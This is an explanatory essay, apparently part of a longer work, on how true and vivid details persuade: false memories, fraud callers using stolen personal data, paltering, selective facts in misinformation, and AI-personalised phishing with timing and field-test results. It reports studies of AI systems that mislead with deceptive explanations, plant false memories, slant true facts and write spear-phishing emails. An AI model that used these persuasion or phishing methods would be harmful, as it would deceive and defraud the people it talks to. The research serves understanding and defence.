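People can also infer too much from details that have nothing to do with the claim in dispute. In 1989 Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus had mock jurors read about a trial for robbery and murder. In one version, an eyewitness said that the robber had picked up a few items in the shop. In another, the witness named them as Kleenex, Tylenol and a six-pack of Diet Pepsi. The items had no bearing on who the robber was, but the detailed testimony had more influence on the jurors' judgments of guilt. The jurors seem to have thought that a witness who remembered the items must have been paying attention and would also remember the robber's face.

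A witness's memory for the surroundings is a poor guide to whether they identified the right person. Gary Wells and Michael Leippe staged a theft in 1981 and found that witnesses who identified the thief correctly remembered less about the surroundings than those who picked the wrong person. Someone studying a face has less attention left for everything else. Bell and Loftus's jurors were also reading a short summary, in which a few brand names stand out more than they would in days of real testimony.

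Like verbal detail, a related photograph can make people more likely to judge a claim true even when it gives no evidence for the claim, perhaps because it helps them imagine what the claim describes. Explanations can also have this effect. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 1,200 people judged news headlines or trivia statements, saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their judgments. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. Incorrect verdicts were especially convincing when they came with a reason. The reasons did not have to contain anything true, so the result concerns the persuasive effect of explanations rather than of true details.

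Extra detail can even make people violate a basic rule of probability, which is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

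Professional forecasters made a similar error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), even though any outcome that fit the second description also fit the first. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

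Critics have argued that such problems partly measure how people understand the question. A student may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, the share who made the error fell from 91% to 22%. People can therefore avoid the fallacy, but few convert what a caller says into frequencies while listening.

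The fake bank caller benefits from this whenever he adds a detail that the woman can't confirm. "A man in Leeds bought your card number and is emptying your account" can't be more probable than "someone is emptying your account", although it may sound more convincing. Details she can confirm, such as her visit to the garden centre, make the story more vivid without making it less probable, because she already knows they are true.

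### False memories built on true details

True details can also help persuade people that they remember something that never happened. In the best-known study, which Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995, 24 people read four stories about their own childhood. Three were true and came from a relative. The fourth was a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre as a small child, which the researchers made plausible with facts from the relative, such as where the family used to shop. Six of the 24 came to remember the false event fully or in part. In a 2023 replication with 123 people, 35% did.

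In 2004, Stephen Lindsay and colleagues asked 45 students to try to remember three events from their school days, one of which was an invented prank involving a teacher's desk. About half of the students also received a real photograph of their class from the year of the supposed prank. The photograph didn't show the prank, but about two thirds of the students who received it reported false memories, compared with about a quarter of the others. Both groups heard the same story and made the same effort to remember, so the photograph probably caused the difference, although the sample was small. It may have helped students picture the classroom and the teacher, and people can mistake a vivid image for a memory.

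Researchers disagree about how often such methods produce real memories. In 2017, Alan Scoboria and colleagues used a single standard to recode transcripts from eight studies with 423 participants. They classified 30% of the cases as false memories, and in another 23% the person had accepted the event to some degree. The rate of false memories was 46% when the suggestion included information about the participant's own life and an exercise in imagining the event, but no picture of it. Because these conditions were combined, the figure doesn't show how much the personal information added by itself. Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews reviewed the same kind of study that year and concluded that only about 15% of participants had experiences that would count as full memories. Some of the higher figures may include people who believed a parent's claim that the event happened but didn't remember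 it.

These studies also used methods that a fraudster would find hard to copy in one telephone call. Participants usually tried to remember the event over several sessions, and they trusted the supposed source, a family member. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes a more recent experiment in which people read an article and then had a single conversation about it with a chatbot that introduced slight inaccuracies. They formed false memories of what they had read and became less confident about what they remembered correctly. But the researchers tested them straight away, on an article that had no personal importance to them and was their only source of information. People remembering their own lives can often ask someone else who was there.

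## Why a stranger who knows personal details seems genuine

When the fake bank caller reads out the last four digits of the woman's card, she may reason that only her bank would know them. That inference is good only if fraudsters rarely have the digits, and Bayes' rule quantifies how much it weakens as more of them do.

Suppose before she hears the digits, she thinks the caller is as likely to be a bank employee as a fraudster. A real employee knows the digits 99% of the time. If a fraudster knows them 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 99, and a correct answer makes the caller 99% likely to be genuine. Then thieves steal a shop's customer records, and a fraudster now knows the digits 60% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.65 (0.99 divided by 0.60), and the same correct answer makes the caller only about 62% likely to be genuine. The call sounds the same as before, so unless she has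 heard about the theft, she will probably still think the caller is 99% likely to be genuine.

| Share of fraudsters who know the digits | Chance the caller is genuine, if she first thought 50% | Chance the caller is genuine, if she first thought 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 10% | 91% | 71% |
| 60% | 62% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic. A fraudster with a stolen list phones the people on it, so nearly everyone he calls hears their correct card number. Hearing hers is therefore no evidence that the caller is genuine. She may be comparing him with the people she passes in the street, who aren't phoning her and could hardly ever recite her card number.

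More details may not help much either. If fraudsters each had a 60% chance of knowing her card digits, a 60% chance of knowing her address and a 60% chance of knowing her last purchase, all independent, a caller who got all three right would be about 82% likely to be genuine. But a stolen record tends to contain several details. If every fraudster who has one of the three has them all, three correct answers are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance stays at 62%.

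Some evidence suggests that people overestimate how private their details are. For *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) sent students at Indiana University emails that seemed to come from their friends. They had found out who was friends with whom from public information on social networking sites. When they revealed the experiment and opened a website for comments, many students assumed that the researchers had got into their address books or email accounts. A student who thinks that only friends can see a friendship has good reason to trust an email that uses it.

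### What victims say convinced them

Krebs on Security (2018), a news site about computer crime, describes a real fraud much like the invented one. Matt Haughey, a writer at the software company Slack, got three calls in quick succession from a number that matched his credit union's, and he answered the third. A woman told him that the credit union had blocked two suspicious charges in Ohio, and she read out the last four digits of the card in his wallet. Later she read out his home address. She also asked for his mother's maiden name, the security code on the back of the card and his PIN, and he gave her all three. Somebody then used a counterfeit copy of his card to spend more than $2,900 at a supermarket near Atlanta and withdraw almost $500 in cash, which left him with $300.

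Haughey noticed something was wrong when the woman offered to keep his card working for a trip to California, although she had just told him that criminals were using it. He decided she was doing him a favour. The request for his PIN alarmed him more, and he asked her to repeat it before he answered. "I balked at challenging her because everything lined up," he said afterwards. He also mentioned the familiar number and her professional manner, so the card digits were only part of what persuaded him.

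In a second case from the same article, the caller held back a true detail until his target became suspicious. Cabel Sasser, who runs a software company, had just dealt with two real frauds on his company's card when a man rang from what looked like his bank's number. Sasser became suspicious when the man asked for his current PIN, which he thought a bank would already have. The man then correctly read out the last four digits of Sasser's Social Security number, though this didn't explain why a bank would need the PIN. Sasser still had doubts, so he rang the number printed on his card and learned that the bank had found no fraud.

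Curt, a Canadian reader of the site, asked his caller what address she had on file. She got it right, but he knew that his address was easy to find, so he kept testing her and hung up when she asked for his date of birth. He was using something like the 60% figure, while many of the Indiana students seem to have used the 1% figure.

Some callers have no true details about their target, so they supply details of their own. *Details of a Scam* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a man who claimed to work for Chase bank and asked for nothing at first. He gave his target two "cancellation codes" and a long case number, then offered to transfer the call to his supervisor. When the supervisor asked for the case number, the target read it back. This felt like a security check, but it only confirmed that the two men were working together. By then, the target was ready to do whatever the supervisor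 suggested.

Using a person's name can be enough to make some people respond to a scam. Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, showed 12 people in Munich simulated scams in several formats and asked whether they would respond. Some said they would click because the email addressed them by name, even though the researchers had told them to pretend the name was theirs. Overall, participants said they would respond to 53% of the emails that used the name and 48% of those that did not, a difference of about three answers out of 60.

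These accounts come from a few people, several of whom work in technology, and people don't always know what persuaded them. Experiments can better separate the possible causes by varying what the caller or sender seems to know.

### Workplaces, universities and friends

A caller can sound well informed without knowing anything about the individual. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, used an automatic dialler to call the work phones of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University, who didn't know about the experiment. Each call used one of ten recorded messages, with 300 people assigned to each message. Seven messages claimed to come from the US tax authority, the IRS, and three from an invented university office that supposedly handled tax forms and pay. Anyone who pressed 1 to continue heard a request for the last four digits of their Social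 Security number.

For ethical reasons, the researchers recorded only whether people pressed any digits, not which ones. They counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered digits and didn't say afterwards that the call had failed to convince them. By that measure, the most successful version tricked 31 of 300 people (10.33%). It told staff to update their tax information before the next payday, and the phone displayed the name of the invented office. The same message without the name on the display tricked 21 people, a difference that could be due to chance. A university message about a bonus tricked 18, and the IRS versions tricked between 1 and 12 each.

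In their main comparison, Tu and colleagues found that two university versions of the call tricked 39 of 600 people, while two IRS versions tricked 3 of 600. This difference probably overstates the effect of the workplace story, because the university calls showed a local number and those two IRS calls showed a Washington one. Another IRS version showed a local number and tricked 6 of 300 people. The most similar university version tricked 21, still more than three times as many. Public warnings about IRS scams may explain some of the remaining gap, since several people gave them as their reason for not believing the call.

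The university story seems to have worked mainly by keeping people on the line. About 18% of people who got a university call pressed 1 to continue, compared with 5% of those who got an IRS call. Among those who pressed 1, similar shares went on to enter digits, 55% for the university call and 62% for the IRS call. The first two rates would be higher as a share of people who heard the message, since most of the calls reached an answering machine.

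In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson used live callers instead of recordings, with 27 different scripts. The 186 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who had agreed to receive a scam call within the next three months. Despite this warning, 58 of them (31.18%) gave the caller the requested information. Callers succeeded 43.53% of the time when they claimed to be from the registrar's office and 35.29% when they claimed to be from the IT office, but only 6% (3 of 50 calls) when they claimed to be from the parking office.

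Harris and colleagues attribute this to poor fit, because every student has courses and a computer account but only 62% of the students who got the parking call had the use of a car. Fit can't be the whole explanation, because even if all three successes came from students with cars, the success rate among them would be only about 10%. The parking callers also asked for more sensitive information, such as a driving licence number, whereas the registrar's callers often wanted only an email or postal address. After adjusting for what the caller asked for, the researchers still found that the odds of success were about 3 times as high for the registrar's office and 4 times as high for the IT office as for the parking office. Because so few parking calls succeeded, the true ratios could be barely above 1 or far higher than these estimates.

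The largest difference in these early experiments came from apparent friendship. In the Indiana experiment, in April 2005, the emails led to a website that asked for the student's university password but was clearly not the university's. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from an unknown person with a university address. Jagatic and colleagues had picked students who revealed a lot about themselves online, so the rates may not apply to students in general. The experiment also didn't test knowledge of a friendship on its own, because the email showed the friend's name and address as its sender. Fewer students might have entered their passwords if a stranger had merely mentioned the friend.

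In a later experiment, participants chose how to use what they knew about a target. Xu (2023), in *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning*, put students into 28 groups of four. In each group, three students played office workers and sorted through an inbox, believing that the study was about how people manage email. The fourth played an attacker and sent each worker three deceptive emails, for a total of 252 across all groups. Half of the attackers knew only basic facts about the fictional workers, such as their names, birth dates and education. The other half also knew about their families, banks, jobs and colleagues.

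The odds that a worker would reply to a deceptive email, or flag it for later, were 2.97 times as high when the attacker had the extra information. *Personalized persuasion* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan, 2023) describes these workers as 2.97 times more vulnerable, but the probability rose by less than the odds did. Attackers with the extra information also worked harder, making about 167 more edits to each email, and emails with more edits did better.

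Among attackers who had plenty of information, using more kinds of it made no reliable difference, although the comparison involved few emails. Including the target's name made no reliable difference either. Whom the attacker impersonated did seem to matter. The odds of a response were about 13 times as high for a supposed friend as for a company, and 26 times as high for a supposed colleague. These estimates are very rough, and the second could plausibly be from 5 to more than 100. Still, they suggest that personal information helps an attacker mostly by showing which sender and story would suit the target. The workers were fictional, so no participant could have thought "only a colleague would know this about me".

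### Four levels of workplace detail

Francia and colleagues had 180 working adults in the United States supply their real job details and the first name of a coworker. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of the four levels of information. Four emails failed to arrive, which left 1,436 ratings.

| What the model knew | Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Would open the link |
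|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The levels did not add equal amounts. Knowing someone's job responsibilities made no difference to how many people would open the link, and only the highest level was clearly better than the lowest on that measure. Compared with the lowest level, the highest raised the rating by 7.6 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the odds ratio for choosing to open the link was 2.29. People were about 1.35 times as likely to choose the link at the highest level (43.0% against 31.9%). If each level is assumed to add the same amount, the rating rose by 2.40 points a level and the odds by 28%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1 (1.28³) over the three steps from lowest to highest.

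Much of the gain at the highest level seems to have come from emails in which a named person mentioned the participant's coworker. These 300 emails had an average rating of 65.7, and people would have opened the link in 47.3% of them. Based on the published figures, the other 58 emails at that level averaged about 57, and people would have opened the link in only about 21% of them. The model had the same amount of information for both groups, so how it used that information may have mattered more. However, the model chose the senders itself, so the emails may have differed in other ways, and 58 is a small number. The model never wrote as the coworker, so the study did not test the kind of impersonation that worked so well in Indiana.

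Personal details also affected what people did when they didn't click. At the lowest level of personal detail, 37% of these people would have reported the email as phishing, compared with 28% at the highest level, where more chose to delete it instead. As a share of all the emails, reports fell from about 25% to 16%. Companies rely on such reports to warn other staff, so they might receive the fewest warnings about the emails that contain the most personal detail.

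The participants knew the phishing was simulated, so the 43% doesn't estimate how many employees would click at work. They also saw no real emails, so the study can't show whether personal details make people worse at telling real messages from false ones. Participants may have judged how good an example of phishing each email was, rather than answering the question they were asked. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a field test with unsuspecting recipients, also found that personalisation raised clicks, and by a larger amount.

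Age, gender, experience of phishing and confidence in spotting it made no reliable difference to the results. About 93% of the participants were at least somewhat confident that they could detect phishing.

### What a wrong detail costs

A wrong detail can hurt a fraudster's credibility far more than a right one helps it. In the bank example after the data theft, a real employee gets the digits wrong 1% of the time and a fraudster 40%. If the woman starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the caller is genuine, a right answer raises that chance to 62%, but a wrong answer lowers it to about 2%.

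Francia and colleagues asked participants what made the best and worst emails convincing or unconvincing. Personal relevance came up 329 times, and in a third of those cases it counted against the email. One email told a participant to bring their lesson plans, but the participant didn't use any. Another claimed to come from an events coordination team that the participant's workplace didn't have. The model had generated plausible details for the kind of job it was given, but the person who did that job could see at once that they were false. Some participants also distrusted vague details, such as a conference that the email did not describe.

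Emails with correct facts could still fail, because a stranger who knows someone's job may not know the habits of their workplace, which are less likely than a job title to appear on a public profile. Participants mentioned the means of communication 62 times, and 58 of those comments were negative. One would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of following a link in an email, and another would have expected a telephone call. Tone also made some emails suspicious. One participant found a greeting "way too white collar" for the people they worked with.

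Suppose that 30% of people click on a message with no personal detail, 36% click on one with a correct detail, and 5% click on one with a wrong detail. Adding a detail then increases clicks only if it is right more than about 81% of the time. This is one reason to expect fraudsters with poor information to send vague messages.

But people don't always treat a mismatch as a warning. Because of a programming error, Jagatic and colleagues sent 260 students an email that was addressed to somebody else and appeared to have been originally written by the student who received it. Even so, 53% entered their passwords, compared with 72% when a normal email came from a friend and 16% when it came from a stranger. The faulty email was meant to test a different message from the normal one, so the 19-point gap between it and the friend's email is only a rough measure of the error's effect.

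People can also disagree about whether a request fits the supposed caller. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, two people said the university call convinced them partly because it asked for only the last four digits of their Social Security number. Two others rejected it because they thought a real payroll office would need the whole number.

### When the request raises doubts

A caller who has established who he is must still ask for something, and people are often more wary of the request than of the caller. Students in Harris and colleagues' study gave their email address in 33 of 44 calls, but only 1 of 58 gave a Social Security number. In Francia and colleagues' study, about three quarters of the comments on an email's request were negative.

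Armstrong, Jones and Namin, in *How Perceptions of Caller Honesty Vary During Vishing Attacks*, tracked these doubts over the course of a conversation. They had 24 people read eight scam calls, adapted from real ones that had succeeded, and rate the caller's honesty from 1 to 6 after every sentence or two. In four of the calls, the caller asked for something sensitive, such as a PIN or a customer's records, and in the other four for something that seemed harmless, such as a colleague's name or a banking term.

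Readers trusted the callers at first, as truth-default theory predicts. In the three sensitive calls where the caller spoke before making the request, the average rating fell from 4.9 at the start to 2.5 just before the request, then to 1.9 when the caller made it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that ratings fell before the request because the callers' stories, about failed computer systems or suspicious payments, were unusual enough to make people wary. In the calls with harmless requests, the ratings never fell much below 5, although those callers were also lying and could use the answers to sound like insiders in a later call.

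The readers had been warned that some speakers might be deceptive, and they had time to think, so someone on the phone would probably be less suspicious. The study also didn't vary how much the callers knew about their targets.

After the sensitive requests, the ratings recovered slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2 in the calls that continued, though this could be due to chance. The callers had used the time to explain why they needed the information, and one had offered a security code. When Haughey hesitated over his PIN, his caller also gave a reason, saying she only wanted to put the same number on his new card. He believed her because she already had his address and card digits.

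## How true facts mislead without any false statement

The fake bank caller has to lie at some point, because he doesn't work for the bank. The real bank employee who sold the woman card insurance misled her without saying anything false.

He selected two alarming facts from what he knew about card theft, the rise in thefts and the garden centre's loss of customer data, and omitted the refund that made them harmless to her. He also presented them as a danger to her rather than as routine news. People usually assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters to the subject, so she inferred for herself that the data theft threatened her savings. She could have questioned either fact, but she could hardly ask about a refund she had never heard of.

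Framing can change a judgment without changing the facts. "Card theft rose by half" and "card theft rose from two customers in 10,000 to three" can describe the same increase. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models slant true facts in pursuit of a goal, cites earlier studies in which people made different judgments when given equivalent descriptions. The order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affected how people interpreted them.

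A true story can mislead by leaving out a single number. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

Selection misleads people who treat chosen facts as a fair sample. Suppose there are ten facts about any used car. Nine are good if the car is sound, and four are good if it is bad. A buyer thinks the two are equally likely, then learns three facts at random, all of them good. A sound car would give this result 70% of the time and a bad one about 3%, so the likelihood ratio is 21 and the chance that the car is sound rises to 95%. But a seller who chooses the three facts can find three good ones about either car. The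 ratio is then 1, and the chance stays at 50%, even if the buyer confirms that all three facts are true.

People can also share facts selectively without planning to deceive anyone. Ndiaye (2026) gave 1,200 US adults the chance to pass verified immigration statistics to people who held inaccurate beliefs. Participants did so more than 80% of the time, but they were about 8 percentage points more likely to share a statistic that suited their politics.

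### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the word *paltering* for making true statements to leave a false impression. One of its examples is Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made the sentence true, because the relationship had ended months earlier. Paltering differs from lying by omission, in which the deceiver only keeps quiet while the other person stays mistaken. The insurance salesman was paltering because he did more than keep quiet.

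Many people who palter, or mislead with true statements, don't think of it as lying. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard, and 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies that often. The survey also found that 32% considered their palters honest, compared with 5% for their lies.

In an experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. The buyer asked if it had ever had problems. Some people could choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter, a true but misleading statement about how well the car had started in freezing weather. Nobody could choose between a palter and a lie. The lie gave them an 80% chance of a $1 bonus, the palter 60% and the truth 30%. Despite the palter's lower chance of a bonus, 71% of those who could palter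 did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

Paltering also worked nearly as well as lying. In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, who worked for the researchers, planned to develop it commercially. The students knew that the buyer's firm built homes, and they asked about the plans for the land. The buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

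| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after sellers learned the plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were small enough to be due to chance. Before the students learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. However, the study included no buyer who simply avoided the question. The students already associated the firm with housing, so the palter may have done little more than leave that assumption in place.

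A direct question helps only if the questioner insists on a direct answer. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who asked no direct question never heard about the fault. The land owners did ask about the buyer's plans, but they accepted an answer about the buyer's past.

Palterers rate their own honesty higher than their targets do. In an online version of the land sale with 98 pairs of participants, buyers instructed to palter later rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had dealt with rated it at 2.8. Following instructions may have made the buyers more forgiving of themselves. But there was also a gap, though a smaller one, among 258 people who imagined being either the seller or the buyer in a car sale. On an index of honesty and trustworthiness, those imagining themselves as the seller gave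 themselves 3.4, while those imagining themselves as the buyer gave the seller 2.5. Rogers and colleagues explain that palterers focus on the truth of what they said, while targets focus on the false impression it gave them.

In the online land sale, paltering made negotiations more likely to fail, even before the sellers found out about it. Buyers told to palter failed to reach a deal 15% of the time, compared with 2% for buyers told to be honest. Among pairs that did reach a deal, the buyers told to palter made 16% more profit, but when the failures are included, the two groups' average profits were almost identical.

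Francesca Gino, who co-wrote *Artful Paltering*, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who collected the data for *Artful Paltering*. In it, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The experiments therefore don't appear to rely on data she collected.

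### Effect per view and total effect

A deceptive message that persuades few of its readers can still do more harm than a stronger one if far more people see it. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this reasoning to news about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they measured how each headline from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. The only feature that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. The researchers used this to predict the effects of all 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on the platform in the first three months of the vaccine's rollout in 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had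 viewed the link.

Per view, the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced vaccination intentions more than unflagged stories did. But the flagged stories received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, or about 8 million. One headline from a respected news outlet suggested that a doctor had died because of the vaccine, and it received 54.9 million views. The researchers estimated that, in total, unflagged stories sceptical of the vaccine reduced intentions 46 times as much as flagged stories did.

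A misleading headline can do less harm per view than a false one but more harm in total if many more people see it. As an invented example, suppose a false headline puts off 20 in every 1,000 people who see it, and a misleading one puts off 5. If 1 million people see the false headline and 100 million see the misleading one, the false headline puts off 20,000 people and the misleading one puts off 500,000, which is 25 times as many.

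The doctor did die two weeks after the vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline on Facebook probably never opened it. They could easily infer from the order of events that the vaccine caused the death. If 1% of people die in an average year, about 380 in every million will die in any two weeks, so stories like this would appear during a mass vaccination campaign even if the vaccine were harmless.

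Penn Engineering reports Allen's estimate that the unflagged stories may have lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points, or very roughly 3 million people. The estimate extrapolates from 130 headlines to thousands, and it relies on intentions stated in a survey rather than actual vaccinations. Participants also had to look at headlines that a Facebook user might scroll past.

The figure of 46 is also not a clean comparison of truth with falsehood, because "unflagged" stories are simply those that fact-checkers had not marked as false, and some may be falsehoods that nobody checked. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, 17 times the share that flagged stories received. Still, some of the most influential links were articles from mainstream news outlets.

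### Selected facts against fabrications

The flagged headlines may have had more effect per view because they made more alarming claims, whether or not those claims were false. A fairer test would compare true and false articles with the same slant. For *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write such articles. Each was positive or negative and contained selective facts from mainstream news, exaggerations or fabrications. The fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selective facts.

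*Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024), a pilot study by two of the same researchers, shows that a single event can supply facts for either a positive or a negative article. The researchers had a language model sort sentences from real coverage of a rise in US interest rates in March 2023, then write articles based on, for example, 16 positive facts or 16 negative ones. They also varied the quotations and tone. Reading one slightly slanted article changed people's views of the event, and negative slants had more effect than positive ones.

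Selective facts can replace fabrications only where suitable facts exist. A rise in interest rates helps some people and hurts others, so a writer can find true material for either side. The fake bank caller could truthfully tell the woman that someone is trying to steal her savings, but if she asked whether he worked for her bank, he would have to dodge the question or lie. This may be why fraudsters rely on anchored fabrications, while people selling a policy or a product can often use selected facts instead. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in political conversations, chatbots that supply many facts are more persuasive than those that tell good stories.

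Other research suggests that lying makes a message less persuasive. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 people in total. In the first two, participants wrote and judged messages meant to persuade, and the other two used messages meant to attract attention. Language models wrote some of the messages. Messages intended to be true were more persuasive than those intended to be false, and people were more willing to share them. A message's persuasiveness depended mainly on how true it seemed, while sharing depended more on positive emotion and social engagement.

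People tend to overestimate how much more believable the truth is than a lie. In one experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More*, 100 students each recorded a video about a real news story and one about a story they had made up. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51% of the time. Viewers actually believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. Students who thought their lies were especially convincing were no more successful than the others.

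This mistake may keep some people honest. In a later experiment, students could choose whether to lie or tell the truth in a video, and lying paid twice as much. When they earned the money only if a viewer believed them, 67% told the truth, compared with 18% when they earned it regardless.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found that correct answers had little persuasive advantage over wrong ones. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, who argued for an assigned answer. Correct answers were more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their original answer.

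Most of these findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. Fay and colleagues compared messages meant to be true with messages meant to be false, and an article made of selective facts would count as true. If messages persuade mainly by seeming true, someone who misleads people with accurate facts also benefits. The Facebook study compared headlines that made different claims, so a false one could have more effect per view just because it was more frightening. In the video experiment, viewers could barely tell truth from lies, so truthful videos could gain little advantage from being true.

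Fay and colleagues found an advantage for the truth, while Allen and colleagues found none, and these results are harder to reconcile. Perhaps fabrications written like news reports seem as true as real facts, while messages people made up for a game do not. But Fay and colleagues also used some messages from language models, so writing quality may not explain the difference. Either way, an advantage for true messages doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, since the insurance salesman would have it too.

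### Checking sentences and checking conclusions

Fact-checkers test what somebody has stated, so they could catch the false half of a half-truth. But they would only confirm the salesman's two facts, and the woman might then trust him more.

The Facebook estimates suggest that unflagged stories did 46 times as much harm as flagged ones. If so, removing every flagged story would have prevented only about 2% of the combined harm (1 part in 47). That figure leaves out any harm that flagging had already prevented. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, flagging curbed the impact of the false stories. Without it, more people might have seen them, and they were more harmful per view than the unflagged stories.

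Rand advises news editors to ask whether a headline is likely to give readers a false impression, as well as whether it is false. Editors could test this by showing the headline to a few readers and asking what they now believe. For the story about military ballots, they could ask readers how many ballots there were. If most guessed in the thousands, the headline would be misleading even though it was true.

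It is harder to agree on which conclusions are wrong than on which sentences are false. A death soon after a vaccination may be legitimate news, and people need to hear about real side effects. Someone who restricts an accurate story about such a death has to decide what the public should conclude from it.

Asking a politically balanced group of ordinary people is one way to avoid leaving that decision to a single editor or company. There is too much misinformation for professional fact-checkers to handle, and Allen (2024), in *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, found that such groups are a promising way to identify it. But volunteer fact-checkers may not be balanced. On Birdwatch, Twitter's pilot programme for fact-checking by users, participants were more likely to challenge posts from people they disagreed with politically.

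Reviewers also have to decide what to look at first. Stanford's *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine skeptical content on Facebook*, the abstract of a talk by Allen, describes a method for finding misleading content at scale by combining crowdsourcing with machine learning. If a platform ranked stories by likely effect per view times number of views, its reviewers would reach the headline about the doctor long before most of the stories fact-checkers had flagged.

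## How AI personalises phishing at scale, and what field tests found

How much a fraudster makes depends on how many people he reaches and how many of them respond. He used to have to choose between sending one generic message to a million strangers and spending half an hour researching one person to write a message only for them. Language models can now do that research and writing for a few cents, and researchers have sent the resulting messages to real people to see how many would click.

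Personalising a phishing message has three stages: finding public facts about the target, summarising who the target is, and writing the message. Two teams have timed people doing this work. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, did the work for four targets and gathered about as much on each as their AI tool usually found. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, did it for 100 targets, with a strict limit of seven minutes each. They also timed a set of small AI models doing it for 4,010 targets.

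| Average time per target | By hand, Heiding and colleagues | By hand, Czybik and colleagues | AI models, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising facts | 23 min 27 s | 5 min | 26.6 s |
| Writing the message | 10 min 10 s | 2 min | 18.6 s |
| Total | about 34 min | 7 min | 45.2 s |

The 45 seconds are processing time on a single graphics chip. No one has to be present for them, and a fraudster with ten chips could work ten times as fast. A person spending seven minutes on each of the same 4,010 people would need about 12 working weeks.

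### The largest field test

Researchers already knew that AI could personalise phishing cheaply. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which Julian Hazell used language models to write messages to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament for a few cents each. Nobody sent the messages, so the project couldn't show whether they worked.

Czybik and colleagues tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. They searched the web for the employees' work email addresses and found public information connected to 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 got a message that AI models had personalised, 100 got one that a senior researcher had personalised by hand, and 600 got one of two generic messages. The other 3,731 employees, about whom the search found nothing, also got a generic message. The two generic messages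 were a human-written password notice and an AI-written survey invitation.

| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
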